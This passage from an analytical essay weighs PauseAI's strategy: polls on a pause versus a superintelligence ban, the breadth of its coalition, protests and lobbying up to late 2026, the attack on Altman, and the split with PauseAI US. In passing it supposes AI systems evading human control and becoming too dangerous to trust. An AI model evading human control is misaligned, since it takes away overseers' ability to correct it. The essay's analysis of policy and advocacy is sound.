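The last two rows come closest to PauseAI's proposal. A majority preferred a halt to no rules, but only about a fifth preferred it to mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute concludes that people were rejecting a lack of regulation more than asking for a ban. This may be slightly unfair to PauseAI, because the standards in the question were supposed to stop AI from evading human control. Someone who believed that standards could do this had little reason to want a ban as well.

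The 82% who backed a superintelligence ban only had to agree with a statement, while the 21% who backed a pause could have chosen standards instead. The two figures therefore don't show that a ban is four times as popular as a pause. None of these polls offered standards as an alternative to a superintelligence ban. If one did, the ban might do better than the pause did, or it might lose much of its support too.

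Some evidence suggests that naming superintelligence gives the ban a modest advantage in public support. In the 2025 survey, 57% opposed developing "expert-level AI", which would match skilled humans, at least until someone proved it safe. For superhuman AI the figure was 64%, and 30% said it should never be developed, compared with 17% for expert-level AI. It may be harder to win support for a treaty, whether or not it names superintelligence, since only 55% of voters in the June 2026 poll supported even coordinating with allies on standards.

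### How wide the coalition is

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 908 individual signatories and the support of 313 organisations. It repeats both of the Statement's conditions, but requires a consensus that superintelligence "can" be built safely rather than that it "will" be. The new wording is weaker because scientists might agree that a safe method exists without trusting any particular company to use it.

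Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, signed the statement. A few months earlier he had announced plans to build a "humanist superintelligence", as PauseAI noted with regret. His position could be consistent if he means to wait until both conditions hold. But a statement signed by both Bengio and the head of a superintelligence project probably leaves some important disagreements unsettled, which a rule that stopped training at 10^24 FLOP would expose.

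The other signatures are also hard to interpret, because the superintelligence clause is only one of 33 principles, which also cover children, privacy and company liability. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, supports the "spirit" of the principles but added its own statement about jobs and bargaining rights, which does not mention superintelligence. A coalition like this can put a lot of pressure on politicians to regulate AI, but it is less clear how many of its members would fight for the ban if they could get the other 32 principles without it.

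Fournes's point about precise demands applies here, because PauseAI's members know what the organisation wants to stop, so politicians would find it hard to offer something milder and call it a pause. The ban's supporters could more easily end up with a law against some distant system while companies carried on as before. However, PauseAI's precision also makes its coalition smaller.

### Critics of both demands

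Some people think that either demand would remove the best means of making AI safe. They expect future AI systems to do much of the research on alignment, in which case a short pause might be enough and a long one would waste their help. OpenAI once had a team working towards automating alignment research, and this is a main focus of Anthropic's alignment work. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and that a system capable enough may already be too dangerous to trust. The disagreement depends on whether there is a stage when AI is very useful for safety research but people can still control it. If there is, both a strict ban and a pause could stop development before AI reaches it. Nobody has shown that such a stage exists, and a company that went past it might not be able to correct the mistake.

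Others would rather build defences, such as more secure software, and adapt as AI improves. Scher and colleagues think this would fail against at least some threats. Even where defences would eventually work, attackers could have powerful AI before defenders had fixed every important system. For some weapons, possibly including biological ones, a good defence may never be practical.

Another criticism, which a reader of da Rui and Fournes's appeal passed on from a private group chat, is that once campaigners build enough public pressure, industry or politicians will redirect it to their own ends. The result could be worse than nothing, such as rules that protect the biggest AI companies from competitors, or a halt that only the West observes. The reader took the risk seriously but still favoured campaigning for a stop. Another commenter replied that industry can also capture a regulator created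 without a mass movement, so the argument would count against almost every attempt to regulate AI. Da Rui and Fournes concede that good intentions don't make action better than inaction. Their safeguards are a demand that is hard to tamper with, careful drafting by policy organisations, and members alert to attempts to mislead them.

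## Protests, lobbying and the break with PauseAI US

PauseAI holds protests and writes to politicians mainly to show them that voters care about the danger of advanced AI. Da Rui and Fournes think many politicians who privately agree with the case for a pause will do nothing until they see that voters care.

### Making worried voters visible

They explain this with an imaginary member of the European Parliament. A policy expert briefs her on the risk, and she more or less believes it. But acting would mean fighting an industry her government wants to attract, and no voter has ever written to her about AI, so she drops the matter. If constituents had been writing to her for six months, she might have acted on the same briefing.

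Da Rui and Fournes say they saw this happen at their Brussels conference in February 2026, when Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. Similarly, a politician's staff told a volunteer in Australia that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys showed that most people were worried about it. These stories fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it, because asking for more public support is also a polite way to turn a campaigner down.

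PauseAI doesn't expect the letters themselves to persuade anyone. Da Rui and Fournes rely on Charles Tilly, who studied social movements and thought politicians take a movement seriously when its supporters seem worthy, united, numerous and committed. Many letters, even clumsy ones, can show numbers and commitment, while experienced volunteers make the argument in person. PauseAI also has an online tool, Activoice, that lets supporters send a personalised email in under a minute, which raises the numbers but doesn't show much commitment.

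The moratorium on human cloning doesn't fit the theory well. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that countries reached it without a strong political constituency behind it, but they think AI is different because companies and governments have much more to gain by continuing.

PauseAI US's stated aim is to shift what counts as a moderate position, and a small protest can help if enough people hear about it. In an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, Elmore says that her early protests in San Francisco were big news despite their size, because people had wondered why nobody was in the street if AI was so dangerous. This aim is harder to test than the federation's, because letters and meetings can be counted, while it is hard to tell whether a protest made it easier for a politician to call for stricter rules.

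In practice the two strategies have grown more alike. Elmore told Shapira that she had expected PauseAI US to spend much of its time protesting against companies, but that it now concentrates on getting constituents to talk to their representatives. She moved from San Francisco to Washington in 2026 partly for that reason.

### The record up to mid-2026

The federation's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. Joseph Miller told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that he was one of two people at Britain's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office the same year. Elmore's first protest was at a Meta building in San Francisco, against the release of language models that anyone can download and modify. She says in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy* that her second was one of seven around the world before the British AI safety summit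 that autumn. By May 2024, PauseAI was coordinating protests in thirteen countries ahead of the next summit, in Seoul.

In June 2025, PauseAI returned to DeepMind's London office for what was then its biggest protest. It accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises by AI companies. PauseAI says 60 British politicians from more than ten parties signed an open letter making the same complaint. In its article about the letter, TIME revealed that Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

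This is probably the best sign that PauseAI has changed what a company does. But da Rui and Fournes offer only the order of events as evidence, and Google may have had other reasons. Early access for testers is also much less than the pause PauseAI demands.

About 300 people marched in London in February 2026, from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes call it the largest AI safety protest to that date. PauseAI organised it with groups that campaign on the present harms of AI, and the day ended with a citizens' assembly. Da Rui and Fournes say that people who had come because of present harms arrived at the demand for a pause on their own, but these people were not a neutral panel, since they had just marched among placards demanding a pause.

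The same month, eight members of the European Parliament, about 1% of the total, attended PauseAI's conference there, along with aides and journalists. Stuart Russell gave the main speech. According to da Rui and Fournes, the event led Brando Benifei to suggest that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models move towards conditional restrictions on development beyond certain capability thresholds. Benifei was one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through the Parliament, and his suggestion is close to what PauseAI wants.

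The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected signatures from 152 professors on a statement supporting red lines for AI. A campaign around the AI summit in India, in which twelve chapters took part, produced thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries.

PauseAI US's lobbying is harder to quantify. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of its conference in Washington, describes lobbying training, meetings and a protest. Some local organisers had recruited at festivals and repeatedly gone back to their representatives. The author had expected PauseAI's strategy to be less reasonable, and came away more supportive of its approach. A PauseAI US employee says its top priority is now to have volunteers meet congressional staff in their home districts.

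PauseAI also points to a 2025 US Senate vote. Its volunteers were among those who asked senators to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a large spending and tax bill, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Many other groups also opposed the moratorium, and given the wide margin, PauseAI's calls almost certainly did not decide the result.

Nearly all of these figures come from the organisations themselves. They are good evidence that PauseAI can get volunteers to turn up and politicians to listen on very little money, but much weaker evidence that it changed what the politicians did.

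### The surge of September 2026

Da Rui and Fournes had predicted that a shocking event could suddenly bring in many people. Something like this happened in September 2026, after reports of AI agents hacking companies and a widely covered warning about extinction. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) attributes the warning to an Anthropic researcher who put the chance above 10% within a decade. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, and that supporters protested outside Downing Street on 15 September. Miller told Foot that 10% was "somewhat optimistic" without a pause. Fournes wrote that he and his colleagues thought things might go well for humanity, for the first time in a very long time.

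On 21 November, PauseAI supporters marched from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026) put the crowd in the hundreds, while Mills's *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (2026) put it at around 1,000. Even the higher figure is at most one in twenty of the people who had reportedly signed up in September. The gap isn't surprising, since signing up online is much easier than spending a Saturday on a march, but it shows how much organising remains.

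The march did keep up with PauseAI UK's own trend. *One year of PauseAI UK* puts the doubling time of the group's protest attendance at roughly seven months. At that rate, 300 people in February would become 700 to 800 by late November. If the trend continued from 1,000, a march of 100,000 would still be almost four years away. Da Rui and Fournes want to reach critical mass in two to three years, so they probably need faster growth or more months like September.

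Other groups have begun to demand a halt. On 20 October, Americans held a national walkout to "Freeze AI". Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partners, including a nurses' union and the Women's March, but neither PauseAI organisation. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that protesters at the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters also wanted Congress to pass more thoughtful rules. Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people in a separate march in London on 5 December, according to Mills.

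Elmore could reasonably see the walkout as a success, since a nurses' union now supports a demand that once sounded extreme. But the September news might have produced much the same result without her.

### Is the message still about extinction?

A safety researcher commenting on da Rui and Fournes's appeal complained that PauseAI in Britain, unlike the Australian chapter, did not keep its message focused on extinction. The Australian volunteer who replied didn't dispute this and said a colleague would raise it with the other chapters.

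A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. He says that volunteers try to bring conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction when someone raises another issue, such as data centres. The federation also deliberately appeals to other concerns. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with unemployment and tries to lead people on to catastrophic risks. In France the campaign produced an estimated 1,000 or more emails to decision-makers, but that count doesn't show how many senders went on to consider catastrophic risks.

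At least some of the British message is about extinction. Miller spoke about little else in September, and one of the November marchers told Anadolu Agency that he feared the "existential risk" from the leading companies (*Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, 2026).

A more serious objection is that PauseAI is weak in the United States and China, the two leading AI powers. Da Rui and Fournes reply that some government has to convene the talks, as Britain did for the first AI safety summit, and that enough others have to want them. They also hope visible campaigns in many countries will weaken the excuse that one country can't stop because others never will. That would work much better with a campaign in China, and they admit they have only begun to look for contacts in Asia.

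### Nonviolence and the attack on Altman

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked Sam Altman's home with an incendiary weapon, and police arrested a suspect. Some commentators called the suspect a PauseAI activist. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages there. Anyone could join the server, so this is only a weak connection to PauseAI.

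The attack also drew attention to Stop AI, a separate group. Months earlier, one of its co-founders had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another of its leaders. Goldman reports that this happened during an internal dispute in which the co-founder had reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him in 2025, it has always been nonviolent, and its current leaders are committed to staying so.

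PauseAI treats nonviolence as a fixed rule. It promises to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence, and refuses to ally with groups it expects to encourage violence. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* calls the attacks on Altman morally wrong as well as harmful to the cause. The rule allows some drastic forms of protest. In September 2025, PauseAI expressed "a huge amount of respect" for three people on hunger strike outside AI companies, but said it had not organised the strikes.

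Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that such an attack may have been foreseeable, because people worried about extinction sounded the alarm before they had built a broad coalition to turn fear into political action. Da Rui and Fournes similarly argue for funding PauseAI because frightened people will find more hostile outlets without an organised and peaceful movement. This is plausible, but a movement that grows by telling people they may soon die will also reach some who are already close to violence, and one attack isn't enough evidence to tell which effect is larger.

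### The break of 2026

The federation later applied its commitment to nonviolence to how campaigners talk about people. In an email that seems to date from around September 2026, it withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's current leadership and told supporters, "We do not attack their character. We do not make humans the problem." Campaigners could still point out harmful actions, but the federation thought vilifying people conflicted with nonviolence and would drive away members of the AI safety community who were starting to support a pause.

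The federation was objecting to Elmore's habit of publicly condemning people who work for AI companies or are friendly with them. Many of these people come from circles she used to belong to. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she says she spent a decade as a leader in effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can, before she lost both her job and that community over her work on a pause. When Joe Carlsmith, who had worked for one of the movement's main funders, announced that he was joining Anthropic, she wrote just "Sellout". *The moral critic of the AI industry* notes that Carlsmith himself had said the technology had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future.

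In June 2026, Elmore wrote that hesitating to correct people who build dangerous AI "would be to sell out the entire world for their comfort". She sees little point in being gentle, because she thinks the people she condemns have already made a conscious choice and taken the money. Her colleague Alvaro Cuba adds that, apart from such criticism, people who announce a job at an AI company on social media receive almost nothing but praise.

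Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, partly defends her. He objects when she guesses at people's motives but credits her with making uncomfortable truths easier to say. Other defenders point out that the public would hardly be polite to people it believed were risking everyone's lives.

Her critics say she often attacks the wrong people. One AI safety advocate complained that she had repeatedly likened him to a supporter of slavery and had attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended. He said he had asked both organisations to object, and both had refused. Yudkowsky, himself a critic of AI companies, publicly opposed her attacks on Amanda Askell of Anthropic.

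Elmore has also written about "Nuremberg trials" for AI developers. Some people took this as a threat to punish developers for things that were legal at the time, which would give safety researchers at the companies a reason not to cooperate. Others replied that a trial is the peaceful alternative to violence, and that recklessly endangering everyone may already be a crime.

Shaming may do little to bring about a pause, even if Elmore's targets deserve it. A commenter on *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* argues that people who leave the field can only slow it down, because many who remain see no risk and won't be dissuaded. Elmore's best answer is probably that condemnation also changes what the public and politicians think of the companies.

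The federation's rule also has problems. Several people who read the email thought it absurd to treat criticism of someone's character as close to violence. Governments negotiating with a company need to know whether its leaders keep their word, which is a question about character. Da Rui and Fournes themselves describe some leaders as reckless and willing to gamble with everyone's lives, which is hard to read as a comment on actions alone. One reader suggested a better rule, under which the organisation would report what people did and leave individual members to give their own opinions of those people. Yudkowsky said that in the federation's place he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change its name, but he didn't endorse all of its reasoning.

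The dispute was about methods, and the email contained no objection to PauseAI US's policy. Elmore still wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI until it is safe to continue. She told Shapira that development might restart one day. Neither organisation's demand for a treaty includes the trials she has written about.

The federation's own theory has a place for someone like Elmore. Da Rui and Fournes borrow from the strategist Bill Moyer the idea that a movement needs "rebels", who force an issue onto the public agenda, as well as organisers, reformers and ordinary citizens. But Elmore plays the rebel under the name PauseAI while the federation is trying to look mainstream. Before the break, a reader of their appeal warned that only a new name, not disclaimers, would keep the two reputations apart. Both organisations still use the name, though the federation has distanced itself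 from PauseAI US, which lobbies Congress.
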